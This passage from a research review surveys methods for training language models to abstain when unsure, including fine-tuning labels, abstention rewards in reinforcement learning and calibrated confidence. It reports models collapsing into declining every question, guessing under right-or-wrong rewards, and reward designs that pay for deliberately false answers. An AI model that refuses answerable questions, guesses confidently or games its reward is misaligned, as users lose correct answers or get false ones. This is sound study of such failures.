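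The circuit suggests a different explanation of confident errors. On unanswerable questions, contributions in favour of answering build up through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model abstains. If it abstains, late components push the margin sharply down. If it answers, the margin keeps rising until about 90% of the way through, and the later correction is too small to make it abstain. Across the models tested, the share of unanswerable questions that ended with a positive margin ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

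Amplifying the abstention components up to three times reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the commitment components had the opposite effect. A developer could get much the same trade-off by moving the threshold, so amplification doesn't improve the model's ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Amplifying the abstention components to 1,000 times their normal strength still did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

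Surprisingly, when Nguyen and colleagues removed the "commitment" components, decisions flipped from abstaining to answering at a rate of 31.7%, and from answering to abstaining at only 3.4%. The average AUROC of the margin also fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of randomly chosen components. This happened because the gates classify components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether they favour an answer. The name "commitment" is therefore misleading, since these components help the model distinguish the two kinds of question.

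In Haiku, abstention is the default and familiarity switches it off, while in the ten open models a tendency to answer builds up first and abstention comes as a correction. Both accounts could be right, since the models, questions and methods were different, but they suggest different remedies. If familiarity is the problem, the model needs a better test of whether it has the particular fact. If the correction is too weak, the model may already have that test, and training has to give it more influence over the reply.

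### Training a model on its own failures

Fine-tuning is one way to connect such signals to the model's replies. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Ask the model each question and mark the ones it gets wrong.
3. Keep the correct answer as the target for the questions it got right, and replace the target with "I don't know" for the others.
4. Fine-tune the model to give a higher probability to these targets.

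Zhang and colleagues introduced an early version of this method, R-Tuning, in 2023. They asked the model each question once. In their main version, they kept the correct answer to every question and added "I am unsure" if the model had failed it or "I am sure" if it had not. In a variant, they replaced the answer altogether, and later comparisons generally use that form.

The number of attempts at each question affects which answers the model learns to withhold. Suppose a model gets a question right 1% of the time. With one attempt, the question will almost certainly be labelled "I don't know". Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, make 256 attempts and use that label only if every attempt fails. The model has about a 92% chance of getting the question right at least once, so this rule will probably train it to give the correct answer to a question it nearly always gets wrong.

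Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and measured how well the ranking placed right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On a set of factual questions about subjects absent from training, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. But the 7-billion-parameter model did worse with R-Tuning, scoring 74.6 compared with 78.1.

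R-Tuning also made the models decline 87% to 99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, including ones based on false premises or invented concepts. After ordinary fine-tuning, they declined 1% to 35%. These figures don't measure over-abstention, because the sets contained no answerable questions.

In another version, Zhang and colleagues marked the half of the training questions with the most varied answers as "unsure", whether or not the answers were right. This ranked answers better than the original method in 8 of 12 comparisons. In all 12, it also did better than sampling ten answers at test time from a model with ordinary fine-tuning. A model can therefore learn from repeated sampling during training without needing it at test time.

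### R-Tuning on newer models

Zhu and colleagues used R-Tuning's method of selecting questions as a baseline for their method, CRaFT. They trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA and also tested it on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. For the prompt-only version, they told the original model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. The shares of declined questions and the selective errors are calculated from their reported figures.

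| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA: right / wrong / declined | Selective error | Natural Questions: right / wrong / declined | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0 | 33% | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0 | 60% |
| Prompt only | 53.9 / 20.8 / 25.3 | 28% | 31.1 / 38.6 / 30.3 | 55% |
| R-Tuning baseline | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 23% | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 | 60% |
| CRaFT | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 | 20% | 19.0 / 27.5 / 53.5 | 59% |

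On TriviaQA, the baseline avoided 20 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost about 21 right ones. On Natural Questions, it declined more than half of the questions, but the answers it still gave were wrong as often as before, so it did no better than declining at random. The prompt, which required no training, worked better on Natural Questions.

Other results in the same study were better. The baseline lowered Llama 2 7B's selective error on Natural Questions from 71% to 63%. Llama 3 8B also did better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where the baseline lost 3 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 12 wrong ones.

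The "I don't know" labels may not have caused all the lost answers. Accuracy on Natural Questions still fell from 40.3% to 21.0% when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on unaltered trivia answers. The training data for R-Tuning and CRaFT also contained four "I don't know" targets for every ordinary answer, which probably led the models to abstain more often.

Pan and colleagues tested R-Tuning on two newer models, with training data from a different set of factual questions. They measured *abstention F1*, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its abstentions that fall on such questions. Among five training methods, R-Tuning had the lowest score for Llama 3.1 8B on five of six datasets. For Qwen3 8B, it had the highest score on two datasets and tied for the highest on a third.

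The models differed most on questions with false premises. After R-Tuning, Llama declined 46% of the unanswerable ones and Qwen declined 90%. Pan and colleagues think the method depends on how well the original model follows instructions. Their main comparison has no scores for the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much of Qwen's success came from R-Tuning. Many differences between methods were only a point or two. The scores came from a single training run, and the grader was a language model that had agreed with human graders 82.3% of the time.

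### Why fine-tuned models decline too much

Zhu and colleagues identify two ways the training labels can mislead a model. One is that very similar questions receive opposite labels. Suppose the model knows one minor footballer's birthday but not another's. The two questions look nearly the same, but the target answer is a date for one and "I don't know" for the other. If the model doesn't learn to distinguish them by what it knows, it may learn to decline questions about footballers' birthdays in general, based on the form of the question rather than its own uncertainty.

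Zhu and colleagues compared the activations for the two groups of questions and found many pairs with opposite labels whose similarity was above 0.97, where 1 means the activations point in the same direction. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that these pairs caused the unnecessary abstentions. We would also expect poor results on a new dataset if a model had learned which types of trivia question to decline.

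CRaFT tries to separate the groups using certainty as well as correctness. It keeps the correct answers the model was most certain of and assigns "I don't know" to the failed questions the model was least certain of. This reduces the number of conflicting pairs, but it tends to leave out questions the model gets wrong with great confidence, which is where a user most needs the model to abstain.

Labels also go stale, because fine-tuning changes which questions a model can answer. If the model becomes able to answer a question while its target is still "I don't know", further training teaches it to withhold a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it. The probability it gave the right option rose on up to 69% of the 5,175 MMLU questions where that probability had been below 0.5. On TriviaQA, it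 answered correctly more often on up to 23% of the questions it had mostly failed. These percentages overstate how many labels go stale, because they count any improvement, even from 5% to 6%.

CRaFT discards the questions on which the model improved during this trial. Zhu and colleagues say the whole method reduces over-abstention, but it gave fewer right answers than the R-Tuning baseline in seven of their eight tests. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B gave 53.3% right and 9.6% wrong answers with CRaFT, compared with 63.9% and 21.6% with R-Tuning, so the additional abstentions removed almost as many right answers as wrong ones.

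CRaFT does best on the score that Zhu and colleagues designed, which amounts to the share of right answers minus a penalty for each wrong one. The penalty is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers, which is about 2 for Llama 3 8B on MMLU. For that model and test, CRaFT would beat the baseline at any penalty above about 0.9 and do worse below that. In these tests, CRaFT mostly made the models more cautious, which is an improvement only for users for whom wrong answers do enough harm.

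The order of training also matters. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models both to abstain when they lacked knowledge and to refuse harmful requests. Teaching abstention first preserved the models' general ability and the correctness of their answers, whereas teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced both. Developers therefore can't judge a set of "I don't know" examples separately from the rest of post-training.

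Repeating the test during training would keep the labels more current but would require generating new answers each time. Reinforcement learning already does this, because it scores the answers the model gives at each stage of training.

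## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes its own answers to questions with known solutions, and a checker scores them. The checker can be a program that compares final answers, or another language model that judges whether a reply matches the reference answer.

Recent work on abstention mostly uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same question:

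1. The model writes a group of answers, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the answer's *advantage*.
4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

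### Why a right-or-wrong reward trains guessing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If a group contains one right answer, the other seven responses all have the same negative advantage, whether they are false or say "I don't know". If a group contains no right answers, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model isn't updated. Abstaining therefore never has a positive advantage, while a guess occasionally does.

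Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B this way on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions. Both models completely stopped abstaining. Llama's wrong answers still fell from 55.3% to 43.7% of questions, because its right answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. Qwen had declined 32.5% of questions before training, and its right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0% while its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%.

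### Adding a third reward

A *ternary reward* has separate values for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Call them c, a and w. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of pc + (1 − p)w, which is greater than a exactly when

p > (a − w) / (c − w)

With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, expected reward is highest if the model answers only when its probability of being correct exceeds L/(1 + L), as in Chow's rule. The most common choice is L = 1, which gives a threshold of 50%.

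The table shows the effect on a group of eight with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. Under the ternary reward, the mean is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71.

| Response | Number | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +2.12 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.71 |

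An abstention earns 0, which is above the mean, so training now makes abstaining on this question more likely. The right answer has an even larger advantage, so it becomes more likely too. In general, abstaining has a positive advantage exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the 50% threshold.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward. Models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. With retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 37.7% right and 54.1% wrong before training. Training with a right-or-wrong reward changed this to 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong, with almost no abstentions. With the ternary reward, the model got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong, and declined to answer the remaining 36.8%. Fine-tuning with R-Tuning gave 40.1% right and 48.8% wrong.

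Training with the ternary reward therefore improved the original model in both respects. But reinforcement learning raises accuracy even without a reward for abstaining, so the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward is the better comparison. Compared with that model, the one trained on the ternary reward gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

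Raising the abstention reward raises the threshold, so a model should decline more often. Wei and colleagues tried three values of the reward on CRAG with Llama 3.1 8B. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried four on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options each. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option and used IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. In both studies, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of questions answered right, answered wrong and declined.

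| Abstention reward | Threshold | Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG | Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA | Granite 3.3 2B, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 / 26.9 / 15.4 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 / 15.8 / 33.7 | | |

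The Llama results roughly follow the theory. At a threshold of 75%, the model gave about 6 fewer right answers and 4 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than at 50%, so about 63% of the answers it stopped giving were right. At a threshold of 25%, neither model in the second study ever declined a medical question. That makes sense, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

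Granite is much more sensitive. Raising the abstention reward from −0.25 to 0 increased its abstention rate from 7% to 78%, and at 0.3 it declined every question. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the 71-point increase is far too large to be due to chance.

### How a model gets stuck declining everything

If all eight responses in a group are "I don't know", they all earn 0. The mean is then 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that reaches this state on every question stops learning, even if it could answer many of them correctly.

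Gao and colleagues call this the *abstention trap* and examined how it arises. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always has a positive advantage in them. Of the mixed groups that teach a model when to abstain, these were the most common. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, learning to abstain on hard questions can also make it decline easier ones.

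Lowering the abstention reward doesn't weaken this effect. In a group with seven wrong answers at −1 and one abstention at 0, the abstention's advantage is 2.65. If abstaining earns −0.9 instead, the difference in reward and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller, so the advantage is still 2.65.

When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and a batch size of 64, the model quickly came to abstain on every question. With batch sizes of 128 and 256, its accuracy also fell early in training, but by less.

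Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found an even clearer case in *search agents*, models that run several searches before they answer. They gave Qwen2.5 7B a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining, so the threshold for answering was only 5%. An agent trained without the reward for declining got 49.3% of questions right, so the agent trained with it should have answered nearly everything. Instead it declined 99.9% of questions and got none right. Declining takes one step while a successful search takes several, so an untrained agent probably finds the small reward long before it learns to get the large one.

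The agent did not collapse if it first learned from 5,000 examples of successful searches by a stronger model. With an abstention reward of 0.2, it then answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 23.9%.

A high penalty for errors can have the same effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles in which each person always lies or always tells the truth. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −10 for an error, the model's abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell to 10% by step 300, while it still abstained on more than 95% of hard puzzles. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle, for a score of 0. This was far from the best strategy, since the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under the higher penalty.

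Granite's abstention on every medical question is harder to call a failure. With an abstention reward of 0.3, declining every question earns 30 points per 100 questions. The more selective version that Jha and colleagues trained with an abstention reward of 0 would have earned about 32 points on the same scale, only about 2 points more.

A poor checker can also cause collapse. Wei and colleagues tried using a simple rule-based program instead of a language model to check answers. The model trained this way declined to answer about 96% of CRAG questions, and the few answers it gave were all wrong. This is probably because the program rejected right answers with unexpected wording, so answering rarely earned a reward.

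*Abstention as an Action* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically, as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalise errors. The paper argues that constant abstention can disable both the reward and a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, the penalty for moving too far from the original model.

### Models that never try abstaining

The opposite problem occurs when a model never says "I don't know" during training, because the reward can't reinforce a response the model never gives. If all eight answers are wrong, they all earn −1 and provide no signal, just as eight abstentions would.

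Jha and colleagues found this with Granite on MATH, a set of competition problems. The original model declined only 0.03% of problems, even though its instructions allowed it to. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it got 66% right and 34% wrong, and declined none.

They then added a fine-tuning step before reinforcement learning, using data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. Because the replacements were random, they taught the model to use the phrase but not when to use it. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model got 35% of problems right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 39%. Compared with the model trained without the extra step, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 problems, but 31 fewer right ones.

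### Adjusting the reward to what the model knows

Several newer methods try to avoid both problems by rewarding abstention more on questions the model seems unable to answer. Unlike R-Tuning's fixed labels, an estimate of what the model can answer based on GRPO's groups of answers can change as the model learns.

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, treats a question as solvable if at least one answer in the group is right. On a solvable question, a right answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention gets −1. If no answer in the group is right, an abstention gets 1 and a wrong answer gets −1.

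This rule also changes the threshold. Suppose the model has probability p of getting a question right, and the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer. Abstaining earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷. This is greater than p only if p is below about 20%. The threshold rises to 50% if only one other response attempts an answer, and to 100% if none does. The reward therefore encourages answering when most responses are attempts, but can still reinforce abstention once it is common.

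KARL trains in two stages to avoid early collapse. In the first, half the training questions use the right-or-wrong reward and half use the new rule; in the second, all of them use the new rule. When Gao and colleagues used only the new rule, Llama 3.1 8B got 36.0% of Natural Questions right, compared with 42.7% for the full method. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again.

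The next table shows the percentages of questions that the models answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer in two question sets. The models were trained on Natural Questions but not on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, BioASQ | Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 7B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | 43.2 / 35.0 / 21.8 |
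| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 | 60.7 / 39.3 / 0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | 25.2 / 7.0 / 67.8 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 | 43.0 / 21.8 / 35.2 |

KARL gives more right answers than the ternary reward in every column, but also more wrong ones, so some of the difference comes from a lower threshold for answering rather than better judgement about what to decline. If we subtract wrong answers from right ones, KARL still does better in seven of the eight comparisons across four question sets. The exception is Qwen on Natural Questions, where the ternary reward scores 6.8 and KARL 2.1. KARL scores higher there, 51.3 to 26.0, under the scoring formula that Gao and colleagues chose.

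The ternary reward also did worse in *KARL* than in *TruthRL*, which introduced it. In *TruthRL*, Llama's share of right answers on Natural Questions without retrieved documents barely changed, from 43.9% before training to 43.8% after. In *KARL*, it fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. Different training questions may explain the discrepancy, which also suggests that a developer can't predict the trade-off from the reward values alone.

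### Search agents and reweighted abstentions

Zhang and colleagues estimate in advance how often their search agent can answer each training question. If that share is p, the basic reward for declining is 1 − pᵞ, with a minimum of 5% for p. They call γ the "courage" factor. With γ at 0.2, the reward for declining is 0.45 on a question the agent almost never gets right and 0.04 on one it gets right 80% of the time. The agent should then answer when its chance of being right is above about 25%. With γ at 1, that threshold rises to 50%.

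The reward for abstaining also falls when the model abstains more often than expected. In extreme cases it drops below 0, the reward for a wrong answer. Abstaining then has a negative advantage even in groups with no right answers, so training pushes the model away from constant abstention, but it does this by temporarily rewarding false answers more than honest refusals.

This prevented the collapse. With γ at 0.2, the agent averaged 45.9% right and 29.5% wrong on three sets of multi-step questions without the preliminary examples, and 52.9% right and 27.9% wrong with them. The fixed reward of 0.2, which has a similar threshold, gave 48.8% right and 27.3% wrong, so the adjustable reward produced about 4 more right answers per 100 questions with almost no increase in wrong ones. At more cautious settings the advantage largely disappears. A fixed reward of 0.4 gave 46.9% right and 19.3% wrong,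 while the adjustable reward with γ at 0.5 gave 48.4% right and 21.0% wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed unanswerable questions into the training data while keeping a right-or-wrong reward. When these questions made up 30% of the data, an agent that started without examples declined 52.2% of test questions, but one that started with examples declined only 1.8%. The same data can therefore produce far too much abstention or almost none, depending on whether the agent starts with examples.

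In TIAR, Pan and colleagues keep the ternary reward but add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. In the group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, p is 1/6, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.71 to 1.37. If five of the six attempts were right, it would fall from −0.71 to −1.37.

Changing the advantage for abstaining directly leaves the advantages of right and wrong answers unchanged. If the reward changed instead, so would the group's mean reward, which would weaken the signal from a rare right answer on a hard question.

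TIAR doesn't adjust groups in which every response is an abstention, so it can't help a model recover once it has collapsed into always abstaining. It also adds the full 1 point in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, which Gao and colleagues identify as the cause of the trap. Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 steps on 656 questions, so their results don't show whether longer training would be stable.

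TIAR's measured benefit is small. It had a better abstention score than the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with nearly the same average accuracy (72.6% compared with 72.7%). Both measures fell sharply when Pan and colleagues multiplied the adjustment by 0.3, although they were good at 0, 0.5 and 1. Each setting had only one training run, so this irregular pattern suggests that chance differences between runs could be larger than the method's effect.

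### Abstaining part-way through an answer

Models that reason at length before answering could abstain before they finish reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and train a small separate network on its activations. After each token, the network estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for stopping, the system stops as soon as the estimate falls below r.

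Davidov and colleagues prove that with perfect estimates, this rule never has a lower expected reward than always finishing. But it can still stop too soon. Suppose r is 0.4 and the current chance of success is 30%, so the system stops and earns 0.4. Suppose 100 more tokens would have changed that chance to 80% with probability 3/8, and to 0 otherwise. Waiting until then and stopping only if the chance had fallen to 0 would earn 3/8 × 0.8 + 5/8 × 0.4 = 0.55 on average. They account for this "option value of waiting" in their comparison with rules that decide at a fixed point.

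In experiments, the rule did better than deciding whether to abstain based on the question alone or at a fixed token. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Phi-3 normally got 16% right. When it used the rule to abstain on 90% of problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. For Qwen2.5 7B, which normally got 43% right, the figures were 91% and 75%.

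Such high selective accuracy requires giving up many right answers. Per 100 problems, Phi-3 kept about 6 of its 16 right answers, and Qwen kept about 9 of its 43. Stopping early also saves computation. At 90% abstention, the rule saved 92–95% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone whether to answer, which uses no tokens on declined questions.

The language model never trains on the abstention reward, so it can't collapse into always abstaining. A developer can also change r without retraining anything.

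### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another way to avoid collapse is to have the model always answer but also state its confidence. A program can then apply any threshold to that confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the model with a reward that depends on both the answer and the confidence. If the stated confidence is q, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure for forecasts.

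If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which is highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right.

Some penalties reward honest confidence without also rewarding right answers. Suppose the squared penalty is replaced with a logarithmic one, −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If a model is 50% confident and says so, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get 0 by deliberately giving a false answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded penalty that rewards honest confidence avoids this problem if correctness has enough weight in the reward.

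The weights matter for the squared penalty too. If the penalty counted double, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.12, again less than a deliberately false one. *Abstention as an Action* therefore argues that correctness should have the greater weight. Damani and colleagues weight the two equally, so the expected reward for an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right is only 0.01 higher than for a deliberately false one.

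They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from some questions. The model got 62.1% right, compared with 63.0% after training with a right-or-wrong reward. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for the right-or-wrong reward. On six other question sets, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 for the right-or-wrong reward and 40 for the original model.

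A 21-point gap between confidence and accuracy is still large if a confidence threshold decides which questions the model answers. With a threshold of 75%, a model that gives 80% confidence but is right 59% of the time will answer many questions it should decline. On unfamiliar question sets, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with the ternary reward on MATH. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the ternary reward scored higher at every other penalty, especially at high ones. However, they trained a separate ternary-reward model for each penalty, whereas one model that states its confidence can be used at every penalty. When they trained a single model with the penalty given in its instructions, its behaviour changed only slightly as the penalty rose.

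### How many right answers each avoided error costs

The table compares several methods with the same model trained without a reward for abstaining or a penalty for errors. The changes are per 100 questions. The last column shows how many right answers the comparison model would lose for each avoided error if it declined questions at random.

| Method and model | Test | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Lost per error avoided | If declining at random |
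|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward, Llama 3.1 8B (Wei and colleagues) | Four question sets, with documents | 7.8 | 28.9 | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Ternary reward, Llama 3.1 8B (Gao and colleagues) | Natural Questions | 21.4 | 32.2 | 0.66 | 1.29 |
| KARL, Llama 3.1 8B (Gao and colleagues) | Natural Questions | 13.6 | 27.0 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| KARL, Qwen2.5 7B (Gao and colleagues) | Natural Questions | 10.7 | 38.8 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
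| Adjustable reward, γ = 0.2, Qwen2.5 7B (Zhang and colleagues) | Three multi-step sets | 2.3 | 15.7 | 0.15 | 1.27 |
| Penalty of 1, Qwen3.5 4B (Mohamadi and colleagues) | MATH | 1.0 | 5.2 | 0.19 | 7.8 |
| Penalty of 10, Qwen3.5 4B (Mohamadi and colleagues) | MATH | 25.7 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 7.8 |

Every method in the table does clearly better than abstaining at random, so the models have learned something about which questions they are likely to get wrong. If the penalty for an error is L times the reward for a right answer, abstaining is worthwhile when it loses fewer than L right answers for each error it avoids. In every row but the last, abstaining is therefore worthwhile even when the penalty equals the reward. In the last row, it is worthwhile only when the penalty is more than three times the reward, and that model was trained for such a penalty.

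The trained model can look worse when compared with the original model given a prompt that allows abstention. On the medical questions, the original Qwen3 4B got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong, and declined 7.3%. After training with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, it got 55.7% right and 27.0% wrong, so it lost about 10 right answers per 100 and avoided almost no errors. The size of this loss is uncertain because there were only about 100 test questions, but it shows why a study should include the original model in its comparisons.

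### New kinds of question and larger models

Some of the learned caution carries over to new subjects. Training with KARL on Natural Questions cut Llama's wrong answers on BioASQ from 43.9% to 9.5% without reducing its right answers. The Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG also improved slightly on school mathematics, where its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its right answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. R-Tuning, by contrast, made the same model decline to answer 91.3% of those problems.

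The threshold carries over less well. A model that answers only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right should have a selective error below 50%. With retrieved documents, the model's selective error was 26% on CRAG but 51% on MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions, where it rose to 66% without documents. Training a model to abstain can also make it too cautious on other tasks. Gao and colleagues found that training with the ternary reward on factual questions reduced the share of varied reasoning problems that Llama answered correctly from 64.3% to 53.4%, whereas KARL reduced it only to 62.5%.

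All these tests use questions with short answers that a checker can mark. Gao and colleagues point out that a reward with three values is poorly suited to long answers, which may contain many true statements and one false one.

Nearly all the models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The main exception is Llama 3.3 70B, which Wei and colleagues trained. Averaged over their four question sets, its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its right answers stayed at about 51%. They achieved a much larger reduction, 35 points, with Llama 3.1 8B, partly because it made far more errors before training. GPT-5, without this training, got 65.1% right and 28.3% wrong on the same questions.

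## How often released models decline, and how often they should

Most of the models in those training experiments were small and trained for a single study. With the models that companies release, outsiders usually see only the behaviour and have to guess how the model was trained. They can easily count how often it declines, but to judge how often it should, they also need to know which questions it could have answered. This is simplest for questions that have no answer, because any definite answer is a mistake.

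### Questions that have no answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They took 17 existing datasets and made three more by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems, so that only the final question remained. The questions fall into six overlapping groups:

- nobody knows the answer
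- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the problem leaves out a fact needed to solve it
- it is unclear what the user is asking for

In one of their examples, a dog owner asks how much medicine to give the dog and states the prescribed dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges each reply and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Their broad definition of abstention includes caveats, partial answers and pointing out what is missing, as well as "I don't know".

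Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on one set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but neither led on every dataset. Size made almost no difference, since Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. Few of the models' abstentions were on answerable questions, so their main fault on this test was declining too rarely.

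A system prompt gives a model standing instructions before the user's question. A longer system prompt that described when the model should not answer raised recall without much extra over-abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the models' reasoning about uncertainty. Still, the result shows that the models can recognise more unanswerable questions than they decline by default, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models don't fully use the information in their own activations.

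### Reasoning training and abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, were worse at abstaining by 24% on average, although we might expect reasoning to help them notice that a question lacks a necessary fact. This held even in mathematics and science, where they answered more of the answerable questions correctly.

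The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out, and in some cases the model made up the missing information. Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of altered mathematics problems and got worse on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when Kirichenko and colleagues varied its reasoning effort.

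The most likely cause is the reward. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. The first two stages, fine-tuning on examples and training on human preferences, generally improved abstention, except on problems with missing facts. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, made abstention worse, which fits the way a right-or-wrong reward trains models to guess.

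These models date from 2025 or earlier, and *AbstentionBench* does not seem to have been fully rerun on the leading models of 2026. Two newer studies found similar results on narrower tasks. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary counterparts. The ordinary models were better at abstaining than at answering, though this result came from four of the six pairs. Abstention lagged further behind in the reasoning models, which wrote long chains of reasoning about questions they should have declined. The paper proposes rewarding shorter reasoning as a remedy.

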